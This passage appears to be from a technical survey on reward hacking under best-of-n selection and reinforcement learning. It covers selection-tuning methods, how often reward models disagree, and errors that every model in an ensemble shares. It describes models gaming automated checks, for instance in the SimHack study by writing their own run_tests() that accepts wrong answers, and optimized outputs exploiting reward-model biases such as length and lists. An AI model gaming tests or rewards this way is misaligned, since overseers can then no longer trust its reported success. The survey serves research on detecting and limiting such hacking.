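HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, uses true quality scores to decide how hard to search. The developer collects a sample of responses with both reward model scores and true scores, which may come from a stronger reward model that is too expensive for routine use. HedgeTune then looks for the n at which one more candidate neither helps nor hurts, by solving

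∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The developer needs to do this only once and can then keep using the small reward model with the chosen n. In one experiment, small reward models were trained on comparisons labeled by a larger one, sometimes with 25% label noise, and then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where hacking occurred, tuning found the setting with the highest average true reward. In the runs where the small model consistently disagreed with the larger one, the best setting was no selection at all.

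The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. The result comes close to the ideal result of RLHF, with a KL divergence at most about 0.007 higher than the ideal's at equal average reward. A developer can therefore try different strengths of optimization by changing μ, without training a new model each time.

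Randomizing the pool size does not itself protect against an exploit. In the 1% example, Best-of-Poisson with an average of 64 candidates returns the exploit 47.3% of the time, compared with 47.4% for a fixed pool of 64. Any protection comes from choosing a smaller average, μ, which again requires true scores.

Another option is soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with a probability that grows exponentially with its score, so it does not always pick the top one. With 75 candidates, Khattar and colleagues used it to raise the rate of safe task completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for the arm that responded too weakly in simulation. With random position errors, the best setting raised the rate only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single setting was best for every type of error.

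All of these methods adjust the search as a whole. They can make hacked winners rarer, but they don't identify which winners are hacked.

### Coverage and the limits of best-of-n

How much search a developer can use also depends on how often the language model produces good responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* with a coverage coefficient C, where a lower value means better coverage. C is the average, over responses drawn from a better model, of how many times more probable each response is under that model than under the language model. For example, if the language model answers correctly with probability p, and the better model gives the same correct answers in the same proportions but never a wrong one, C is 1/p.

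Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary responses, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall of best-of-n compared with the better model is at most about

C/n + √(n·ε²).

The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as probable. The mean squared error among winners can therefore be up to n times its ordinary value, and the average error can be up to the square root of that.

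The 1% exploit shows how a small average error can become a large one. Suppose the reward model is exact on honest responses and gives the exploit a score of 1 when its true quality is 0. Then ε² is 0.01, and at n = 16 the second term is 0.4, while the actual average overstatement is 0.15. At n = 100 the term is 1, the full range of the quality scale, so it no longer guarantees anything. The reward model would look excellent in a test on ordinary responses, because 99% of its scores are exactly right.

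Huang and colleagues prove that for any large n, there are problems where the loss does grow like √(n·ε²), again up to logarithms. Even with the best n, best-of-n can have a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves one proportional to ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 would then reduce the loss of best-of-n by a factor of only 100. The loss is smaller if the better model never makes any response vastly more probable than the language model does. The researchers suspect that this condition holds for tasks with simple right or wrong answers, and that it explains why a well-tuned best-of-n often works well there.

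Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection. It accepts responses with a probability that rises linearly with their score above a cutoff, and a separate parameter limits how much more probable any response can become. If that limit is tenfold, a 1% exploit can win at most 10% of the time, no matter how many candidates the developer draws. (Yu and colleagues apply pessimism to best-of-n as well, with a method called caution.)

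In experiments with 20,000 responses per prompt, the researchers drew repeated subsamples to compare best-of-n with the pessimistic method. With 8,192 candidates for each GSM8K problem and the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered one language model's accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single response, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. These figures use the best selection strength for each case, so a developer without true scores might do worse. The pessimistic method also loses some of the benefit when the top-scoring response is excellent, because it cannot tell that response from an exploit.

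### Chance and search in training

Best-of-n draws are independent, so a lucky exploit in one pool has no effect on the next, but reinforcement learning trains the model to repeat whatever earned a high reward, so an exploit found by chance early on can change the rest of the run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this with 325 training runs on programming problems, using language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In the main setup, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but didn't show the function. A model could therefore write its own version that accepted a wrong answer. The reward came from automatic checks rather than a learned reward model, but the loophole plays the same role as a scoring error.

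The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. Onset varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random seed. To measure this variation, they split the ten runs of each of eight training recipes in half and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other. The average error was 23.5%, and for one recipe it was 44.5%. SimHack, a simulator fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11.3%. The correlation between its predicted order of the recipes and the actual order was 0.85.

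Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the halfway point, so the initial hacking rate did not determine the onset. The learning rate and the order of the problems also affected the onset. The researchers used SimHack to choose four problem orders, which delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones.

Sampling more responses per problem could make hacking start earlier, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the model being more likely to discover a rare exploit. If 0.1% of responses to a problem contain an exploit, a batch of 16 includes at least one 1.6% of the time, and a batch of 64 does 6.2% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to best-of-n, but in training, reinforcing the exploit can then make it more common and spread it from one problem to others.

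Comparing training runs with different seeds can therefore mislead in the same way as comparing candidate pools. If hacking begins at step 100 in one run and step 200 in another, the runs will disagree at step 150. They will agree at step 50, before either has started hacking, and at step 300, when both are hacking.

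## Swapping the reward model: how often the winner changes

Scoring the same candidates with a different reward model tests the original scores more directly than redrawing the candidates. How much this reveals depends on how the two models differ, because it cannot expose a mistake they both make.

### Ways to change a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large body of text. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a score, called the head, and finetune the result on preference comparisons. They can vary any of these stages:

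| Method | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Initial weights and the sample of pretraining text | Architecture and preference data |
| Finetuning seed | Initial weights of the head and the order of the comparisons | Pretrained model and preference data |
| Bootstrapped data | Which comparisons the model learns from | Pretrained model |
| Low-rank adapters | A small trainable correction to the model's layers | Original weights |
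| Several heads | Only the final scoring part | Everything before the head |
| Dropout | Which internal signals are switched off during scoring | All trained weights |

Bootstrapping means drawing comparisons with replacement until the sample is as large as the original dataset, which leaves out about 37% of them.

Methods that need less compute generally produce less variation. Several heads on one network take the same embedding as input, the list of numbers by which the network represents a response. If the embedding doesn't separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones, no head can separate them either. The heads' scores can still differ considerably. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten heads trained on the same data and attached to the same 2-billion-parameter model. The variance of their scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14.

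*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods: several heads, low-rank adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian linear head. The Bayesian method trains a single head and calculates its uncertainty from how well the training comparisons cover a response's embedding. In the version tested, reversing every human choice would not change the uncertainty formula, so it measures how unfamiliar a response is, not whether the evidence about it conflicts.

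Each method gives a response a score and an interval around it. The comparison counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap, then rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalizes it in incorrect ones. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of heads on one training dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods with a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained to score responses. Calibration was similar across methods in the two models examined, with predicted preference probabilities off by less than 10 percentage points on average.

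These results come from a standard benchmark of response pairs. No optimizer had searched for responses that the reward models would overrate, so good performance on the benchmark may not carry over to winning responses that exploit reward model errors.

### Why scores need a common zero

Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so one reward model might give two responses scores of 1 and 2 while another gives them 11 and 12. Best-of-n picks the same winner with either model, but the models' scores for each response differ by 10, which looks like a large disagreement.

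Such an offset affects the spread of the scores and any rule that uses their minimum or median. In the example, the minimum always comes from the first model. A variance like the 3 to 14 above can therefore include differences in the zero point as well as disagreement about which response is better. The offset doesn't affect top-1 agreement, or the winner when an ensemble averages its scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero during training. They add a small penalty proportional to

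(score of the preferred response + score of the rejected response)²,

which pulls the two scores toward opposite sides of zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook. A simpler option after training is to subtract each reward model's average score over the same candidates.

That subtraction doesn't change the ranking of responses within a prompt, but it can worsen selection across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, subtracted the average score of a separate set of reference responses to each prompt, then kept the top-scoring 30% of responses from all prompts together. The average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, because the subtraction had removed useful information about which prompts had better responses.

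### Agreement among 25 reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of how often the winner changes, varying the pretraining and finetuning seeds separately. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed between copies. They then finetuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

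Two of the tasks used human preference comparisons. In TL;DR, the language model summarizes Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness it continues a conversation as an assistant. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Accuracy for the largest size averaged 71.4% on TL;DR and 69.2% on Helpfulness, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

They nevertheless often chose different winners. For the 3-billion-parameter models, top-1 agreement was:

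| n | Chance | TL;DR, same pretraining | TL;DR, different pretraining | Helpfulness, same pretraining | Helpfulness, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 85.9% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 25% | 74.3% | 61.8% | 74.6% | 66.6% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 49.7% | 32.3% | 46.6% | 34.5% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 43.3% | 26.2% | not tested | not tested |

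At n = 64, two reward models with different pretraining pick different summaries about three times out of four, though they still agree far more often than chance. Changing only the finetuning seed changes the winner more than half the time.

On TL;DR, larger reward models were more accurate but agreed less often on the winner. From the smallest models to the largest, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 71.4%, while top-1 agreement at n = 64 fell from 58.9% to 43.3% for models with the same pretraining and from 30.3% to 26.2% for models with different pretraining. A developer who judged reward models by how often their retrained copies picked the same winner would have preferred the least accurate ones.

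Reinforcement learning further lowered agreement between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 training steps on TL;DR and computed the average rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell most clearly when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. It was also lower between reward models with different pretraining. This fits the idea that training finds responses on which reward models err differently. But training may also make the five summaries more alike, and similar responses are harder to rank consistently, so the fall does not by itself measure how much reward hacking occurred.

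### What this means for selection frequency

Top-1 agreement between pairs of reward models also limits how stable a typical winner can be. For one prompt, let p₁, …, pₙ be the selection frequencies of the n candidates, here the share of reward models from one training recipe that rank each candidate first. Two independently trained models both choose candidate i with probability pᵢ², so

top-1 agreement = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

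This sum always lies between the square of the highest selection frequency and the highest selection frequency itself. With an average agreement of 0.262, the most popular candidate's selection frequency therefore averages between 0.26 and 0.51 (√0.262).

The sum of pᵢ² is also the average selection frequency of a single reward model's winner, because the model picks candidate i with probability pᵢ and that candidate has selection frequency pᵢ. If a developer trains one reward model and takes its best of 64 summaries, on average only 26% of retrained models would choose the same summary.

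If the winners' selection frequency averages 0.262, at most 0.262/0.9 = 29% of winners can have a frequency of 90% or more, so at least 71% would fail a 90% stability threshold. At least 56% would fail a 60% threshold.

At these rates, instability is weak evidence of hacking. Suppose 10% of the winners are hacked and all of them fail the 90% threshold, which is the best case for the test. Then at most 0.10/0.71, or 14%, of unstable winners would be hacked, and the likelihood ratio would be at most about 1.5. A stable result would be very reassuring, but only because the example assumes that hacked winners are never stable. That assumption is unsafe, because Eisenstein and colleagues found hacks that all members of an ensemble rewarded.

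### Near-ties

Much of the instability may come from candidates of nearly equal quality. Suppose two candidates' average scores across reward models differ by g, and each reward model adds independent normal noise with standard deviation s to each score. The difference between the two scores then has mean g and standard deviation s√2. A given reward model reverses their order with probability

Φ(−g/(s√2)),

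where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The order flips 50% of the time at g = 0, 24% at g = s, 8% at g = 2s and 2% at g = 3s.

Larger pools produce more near-ties at the top. If the candidates' average scores follow a normal distribution, the best two differ on average by 1.13 standard deviations at n = 2, 0.48 at n = 16 and 0.38 at n = 64. With noise half as large as the spread of the average scores (s = 0.5), two candidates separated by these gaps switch order 6%, 25% and 29% of the time. The third and fourth candidates are usually close behind, so the chance that at least one candidate outscores the leader is higher still. Agreement can therefore fall steeply as n grows even if no response exploits anything.

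Reward models also seem less reliable when candidates are close in quality. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared reward model scores with human ratings of answers to open-ended questions, and found weaker correlations when people rated the answers about equally good.

Coarse scores also produce exact ties, and if ties are broken at random, the winner can change between runs even when every score stays the same. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values and gave identical scores to 67% of response pairs. With random tie-breaking, the top-scoring response was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

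When GPT-5 instead compared pairs directly, it correctly ordered 66% of the pairs it had previously tied when their reference scores were close, and 94% when they were far apart. This suggests that a change of winner deserves more attention when the candidates' reference scores are far apart than when they are close, but in practice developers don't have those scores.

Landesberg also tested which prompts would benefit most from a better judge. A small gap between the top scores was a weak predictor. Measures of uncertainty, such as disagreement under resampling, did better, correlating at about 0.26 with the improvement from consulting the better judge. Instability is therefore a modest signal of where a choice could improve, but the improvement could come from correcting ordinary noise as well as hacking.

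Some disagreement between reward models is deliberate. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained ensembles to reproduce disagreement between people. In one of their datasets, the average majority was 63%. If 63% of annotators prefer one response, about 63% of the ensemble, by weight, should prefer it too. Two reward models drawn independently from such an ensemble would agree on that pair only 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²). The winner may therefore change between reward models because people disagree about the responses, even if neither model has made an error.

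### Newer reward models

The T5 measurements date from 2023 and used models that are small by current standards, but newer results for pairs of responses look similar. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models from Qwen3, a more recent language model, and found that retraining one configuration with a new seed changed the order of 15 to 19% of response pairs, or 81 to 85% agreement at n = 2. The closest T5 figure, for models with the same pretraining, is 86%. If agreement among the Qwen3 models falls similarly as n grows, their winners from large pools will also be mostly unstable.

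In the same experiments, the number of changed orderings did not reveal a deliberate training fault. The researchers trained one version of the reward model with each prompt's average rating assigned to the wrong prompt. Its accuracy at ranking responses to the same prompt was 66.4%, compared with 68.1% for the version with correct averages. The two versions ordered 16% of pairs differently, no more than two runs of the same configuration with different random seeds did.

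Pretraining still seems to have systematic effects on newer reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in the values that reward models favor to their base models, chiefly Llama and Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained reward models on different base models and controlled for the source and quantity of preference data. Swapping in a reward model with a different base can therefore remove errors that a new finetuning seed would leave in place.

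Swapping the reward model can also introduce a new preference. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models rank responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. If the candidates come from several language models, a swap may change the winner only because the new reward model favors a different model family's responses.

The model family appears to matter less in judgments of whether a task succeeded. *OSReward* (2026) compared 27 AI judges that assessed the work of computer-using agents. On success-or-failure verdicts, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.731 within model families and 0.709 across them. These judges did not have to pick the best of many similar candidates, so near-ties between responses had less influence. The best judges had trouble with the same difficult cases, so a judge from another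 family is not necessarily an independent check.

High agreement between reward models can be a bad sign. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compares the rankings of several open-weight reward models and cautions that closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean better alignment, because models trained on preference data can reward sycophancy.

### Scoring the winner with other reward models

How highly other reward models score the original winner is more informative than whether the winner changes. A response that falls from first to third by a small margin is still a good one, but a response that falls from first to average probably won because of an error specific to the model that chose it.

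Eisenstein and colleagues report this comparison. For the 3-billion-parameter TL;DR models, a random response had an average score of 0.67. The gains of best-of-n over that baseline were:

| n | Gain by the choosing model | Gain by models with the same pretraining | Gain by models with different pretraining | Top-1 agreement, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 78% |
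| 16 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.35 | 40% |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 26% |

At n = 64, the gain is 2.21 points under the reward model used for selection but 1.68 under reward models with different pretraining, so 24% of the gain is specific to the selecting model. Scoring with a model that differs only in finetuning seed removes a little under half of that 24%. On Helpfulness at n = 32, the model-specific share is 19%.

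The share of the gain that remains when measured by other reward models is 24% at every pool size from 2 to 64, while top-1 agreement falls from 78% to 26%. Looking only at whether the winner changes would therefore exaggerate how much less trustworthy the choice becomes in large pools.

A constant share is what the Gaussian model of the winner's curse predicts. If two reward models' scores have a correlation of 0.76 across the candidates for a prompt, the second model confirms 76% of the first one's gain on average, whatever the pool size. The same correlation also predicts how often they choose the same winner. For n = 2 the formula is

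agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(0.76)/π,

which gives 77.5%, close to the measured 78.1%. For n = 64, numerical integration gives about 30%, compared with the measured 26%. Ordinary noise in the scores can therefore account for most of the observed instability. The remaining difference could come from exploited errors, but also from scores that don't quite follow a normal distribution.

The model can also be used to test individual winners. At n = 64, a typical winner scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the average candidate under the reward model that chose it. A second reward model should score it about 1.8 above average, with a standard deviation of 0.65. Such a winner would score below average under the second model only about 0.3% of the time, so one that does is worth inspecting. Most winners, by contrast, lose first place under a second reward model. A large drop in score still shows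 only that the first model's score contained a large individual error. That error may come from a feature that the first model overrates, or from chance.

Shah and Li (2026) show in *Holdout Best-of-N* how to make this kind of evaluation unbiased when a judge's scores vary randomly. With three independent scores per candidate, one can choose the winner by the average of the first two and evaluate it with the third. Rotating the roles and averaging the three results uses all the data, but never uses a score to evaluate a winner it was used to select. One can also use all the existing scores for selection and collect a single new score for the winner. With reward models, a developer would also need the new model's scores for some ordinary candidates, since its zero point may differ.

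The guarantee requires independent errors. Shah and Li analyze a case in which part of the error on each candidate is common to all its scores. Let ρ be the common part's share of the error variance, and let J be the number of scores averaged to choose the winner. On average, the held-out score repeats

Jρ / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

of the winner's overstatement. If half of the error variance is common (ρ = 0.5), a winner chosen by one reward model keeps 50% of its overstatement when another model scores it. A winner chosen by the average of five keeps 83%, because averaging has already removed most of the individual error, and the sixth model shares most of what remains.

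## Errors that all reward models share

Reward models with different pretraining can still make the same mistakes because they have a lot in common, including the human comparisons they learn from and the task they score. Some hacks therefore still get the highest score whichever available model is used.

### Hacks that survived an ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to optimize language models against the average score of five reward models, each pretrained with a different seed, and against each reward model separately. They then looked for ways the outputs had drifted from the human preference data.

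On the Helpfulness task, the optimized models started answering in lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. They made up about half of the answers after optimization against the ensemble, and also after optimization against three of the five individual reward models. A preference can apparently survive averaging even when it is stronger in some ensemble members than in others.

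*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that people also tended to prefer the list version of an answer, and that reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time, so favoring lists may not be an error in itself. But optimization increased the use of lists far beyond the range of the preference data, which contain little evidence on whether half of all answers should be lists.

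On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the original post. Human labelers had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimization greatly amplified both preferences.

A third task, XSum/NLI, rewards a summary for making only claims that the source document supports. The summaries became shorter and lost most of their numbers, whichever reward model did the scoring. The reward models may have scored factual accuracy correctly, since a summary without numbers can't get a number wrong. The problem would then be the objective, which gives no credit for being informative, and another factuality model would also fail to penalize uninformative summaries.

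Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to how reward models behave far from their training data. Earlier research found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but underestimate it for unfamiliar ones. Optimization leads to unfamiliar outputs, on which all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Suppose answers in the training data have up to 100 words, and every ten additional words add about 1 point of quality. Five reward models learn slightly different values for ten extra words: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points. In reality, words beyond the first 100 add no quality. A 200-word answer then scores 8 to 12 points higher than an equally good 100-word answer. This undeserved advantage averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 across the models. All five models prefer the longer answer, so the preference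 looks perfectly stable when the developer swaps one model for another.

### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that averaging removes from those it leaves. In the simplest version of their model, reward model j gives a response the score

score_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is true quality, c is the shared error and u_j is the individual error of model j. The scores are on a common scale, and the errors average zero over ordinary responses and are independent of one another. With J reward models,

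variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u).

Disagreement here means the average squared distance of the reward models' scores from their mean. An error that all the models share moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the disagreement but remains in full in the mean. Adding reward models shrinks only the part of the mean's error that comes from the models' individual errors.

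Two ensembles of five show what this means. In both, a single reward model has an error variance of 1.

| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the error is shared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| No error is shared | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The second ensemble disagrees twice as much, but its average score has a third of the error variance. The last two columns always add up to the error variance of a single model, so among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one that disagrees more is safer. This does not always hold when one ensemble's members are less accurate than another's. Doubling the individual error in the first ensemble without changing the shared error would raise both its disagreement, to 0.8, and the error variance of its average score, to 0.7.

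Under this decomposition, if the individual errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every response, the spread of a response's scores is statistically independent of their average. When the ensemble picks a winner by average score, disagreement among its members about the winner therefore gives no information about how overstated the score is, so the likelihood ratio for high disagreement is exactly 1.

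Disagreement between the models becomes informative when some responses have larger errors than others. Unfamiliar responses might have both larger shared errors and larger individual ones, as in the length example, where each extra word increases both the undeserved bonus and the differences between the models. The formulas can't establish whether real hacks behave this way, which is an empirical question.

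### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that developers cannot estimate the shared error from the scores without further assumptions. Every score contains the sum q + c, where q is the response's quality and c is its shared error. If the quality were lower by any amount and the shared error higher by the same amount, every reward model would still give the response the same score. Anything a developer could calculate from the scores, including rankings, disagreement and selection frequencies, would also be unchanged.

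For example, suppose five reward models give a long answer an average score of 3 and a short one an average of 2. One possibility is that the answers have true qualities of 3 and 2, with no shared error. Another is that their true qualities are 2 and 3, with a shared error of +1 on the long answer and −1 on the short one. The long answer deserves to win in the first case and wins through an error in the second, but all the scores are identical. (The proof lets the amounts differ between responses as long as they average zero, which they do here.)

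To overcome this limit, a developer needs either a measure of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how quality relates to the scores. The stopping rule of Yano and colleagues relies on the assumption that correct responses have the higher average score.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) detects shared errors without human labels by assuming that opposite claims cannot both be true. The paper gives two language models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error, whichever claim is true. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the shared error rate.

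The check misses errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be. In three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes. The check could certify only 2% to 11% as false. Gorbett and colleagues also found that models trained on both claims of each pair rarely contradict themselves, which makes their remaining shared errors harder to find.

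### How much a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab put an upper limit on the winner's curse when an ensemble picks the best of n candidates by average score. If v is the error variance of that average and the errors are normal,

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log n).

The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the n candidates, and the expected value of that largest error grows no faster than √(2v log n). On average, the winner's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount.

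At n = 64, the bound on overstatement is 2.23 for the ensemble in which half of the error is shared and 1.29 for the one with no shared error. With an unlimited number of reward models, the bound would fall to 2.04 with shared error and to zero without it. Squaring the number of candidates raises either bound by 41%.

Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, error correlation and n, with 50,000 prompts for each. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound. They drew the errors from a normal distribution, so the simulation tests the mathematics but not whether real reward models meet the assumptions.

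The bound also holds for other distributions if their tails are, in a precise sense, no heavier than a normal distribution's, but v may need to be larger than the variance. The difference matters for rare exploits. In the earlier example, 1% of responses contain an exploit that every reward model scores at 1 although its true quality is 0. The error variance is about 0.01, which would give a bound of 0.33 at n = 256. But a response with the exploit is selected 92% of the time, so the average overstatement is about 0.92. A valid bound would need a v of about 0.11, and a developer who had estimated only the variance would greatly underestimate the overstatement.

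The candidates do not have to be independent, and a search may use earlier scores to choose what to try next. But the errors must still average zero given the information gathered so far. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by steering the language model toward responses that the reward models overrate.

Afrin and Shihab also derive a version of the bound that applies to scores with a fixed range and estimates the variance from data. They tested it with 80 pairs of responses on GSM8K, where exact answers are available. In all 855 cases the bound was valid but useless, because the allowance for estimation error pushed it to its maximum possible value. They calculate that a precise estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

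### Measuring error with an imperfect judge

Most tasks have no exact answers, so researchers often measure errors against a stronger reward model that they keep out of the ensemble. The stronger model's mistakes then distort the measurements. If it outputs q + η instead of q, the measured error of reward model j is c + u_j − η. The term −η is the same for every member, so it looks just like shared error and does not change how much the members disagree.

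In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true error variance of an ensemble's average was 0.625, but it appeared to be 1.626 when measured against a judge whose noise had a variance of 1. They corrected this by measuring the error separately against two judges and calculating the covariance of the two measurements, which was 0.623.

This correction requires the two judges to make independent errors, which is hard to establish. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation suggests that the two sets of scores did not measure the same thing. Afrin and Shihab recommend judges that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a learned model.

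A judge that shares the ensemble's errors distorts the measurement in the opposite direction. If the judge reports q + c, the shared error cancels and only the individual errors remain visible. Eisenstein and colleagues may have seen some of this effect. Their main evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. They found more reward hacking during reinforcement learning when they instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data.

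### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

A common summary of shared error is the effective size of an ensemble, meaning the number of independent models whose average would have the same error variance. If ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors, then

effective size = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Five models count as five independent models when ρ is 0, but as only 1.7 when ρ is 0.5. Adding more models cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 2 when ρ is 0.5.

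Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models (two DeBERTa, one Gemma and one Mistral) had an effective size of about 1.5 on responses from each of two language models. Using all four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement of the best of 32 responses from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The shortfall in quality shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

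These figures use a held-out Llama-based reward model to measure quality, so part of the apparent shared error could be that model's noise. If it were as noisy as the four reward models, they would have an apparent effective size of 1.6 even with completely independent errors. The estimate of 1.5 is therefore weak evidence of how much error the four models share.

Studies of language models as judges have better reference labels, although they test discrete verdicts instead of reward scores. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority choice of 100 people. The nine judges had an effective size of 2.18 independent judges, and adding any number of similar judges could not raise it above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items,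 but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Some of those items may be ambiguous, which would make the human majority a noisy standard. But the effective size was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with fixed correct answers.

Kohli's figures also give a likelihood ratio for disagreement. The judges disagreed on about 251 (90%) of the 280 items where the majority verdict was wrong, and on about 430 (60%) of the 720 where it was right. Disagreement therefore multiplied the odds of an error by 1.5, and unanimity multiplied them by about 0.26. Unanimity was evidence of correctness, but 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. Nobody had searched for items that would fool the judges, and such a search would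 probably make unanimity weaker evidence of correctness.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models as judges that chose between two responses, as reward models do. The main panel had five open-weight models, each with two prompt styles. A second panel had three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The frontier judges were right 91% to 93% of the time on RewardBench, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

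| Panel | Number of judges | Average error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier and open-weight | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, of over 350 language models, and also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. This held even after controlling for whether the models came from the same company. In one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

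Effective size can hide dangerous cases because it is an average over many items. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors concentrate in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority verdicts become less reliable. A developer who picked an ensemble only for its large effective size could miss this drop in reliability.

### Would more diverse models solve the problem?

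These ensembles may share errors because their reward models have similar origins. A developer could instead combine models from different companies, with different architectures and training data. More varied ensembles do remove some errors. On TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the best of 64 summaries with ordinary ones, using their larger T5 model as the judge. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in finetuning, and 90% with five that also differed in pretraining.

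Combining reward models built on different base models can also cancel some of the values they inherit. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. For one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

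Errors that come from the preference data are harder to remove this way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested four reward models, two based on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the same preference data. When one answer was deliberately vague or full of jargon, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on average. The published averages do not show whether all four models made the same mistakes. But in a sample of the training data, when only one of two responses used jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time, and any model trained on those data could learn the same preference.

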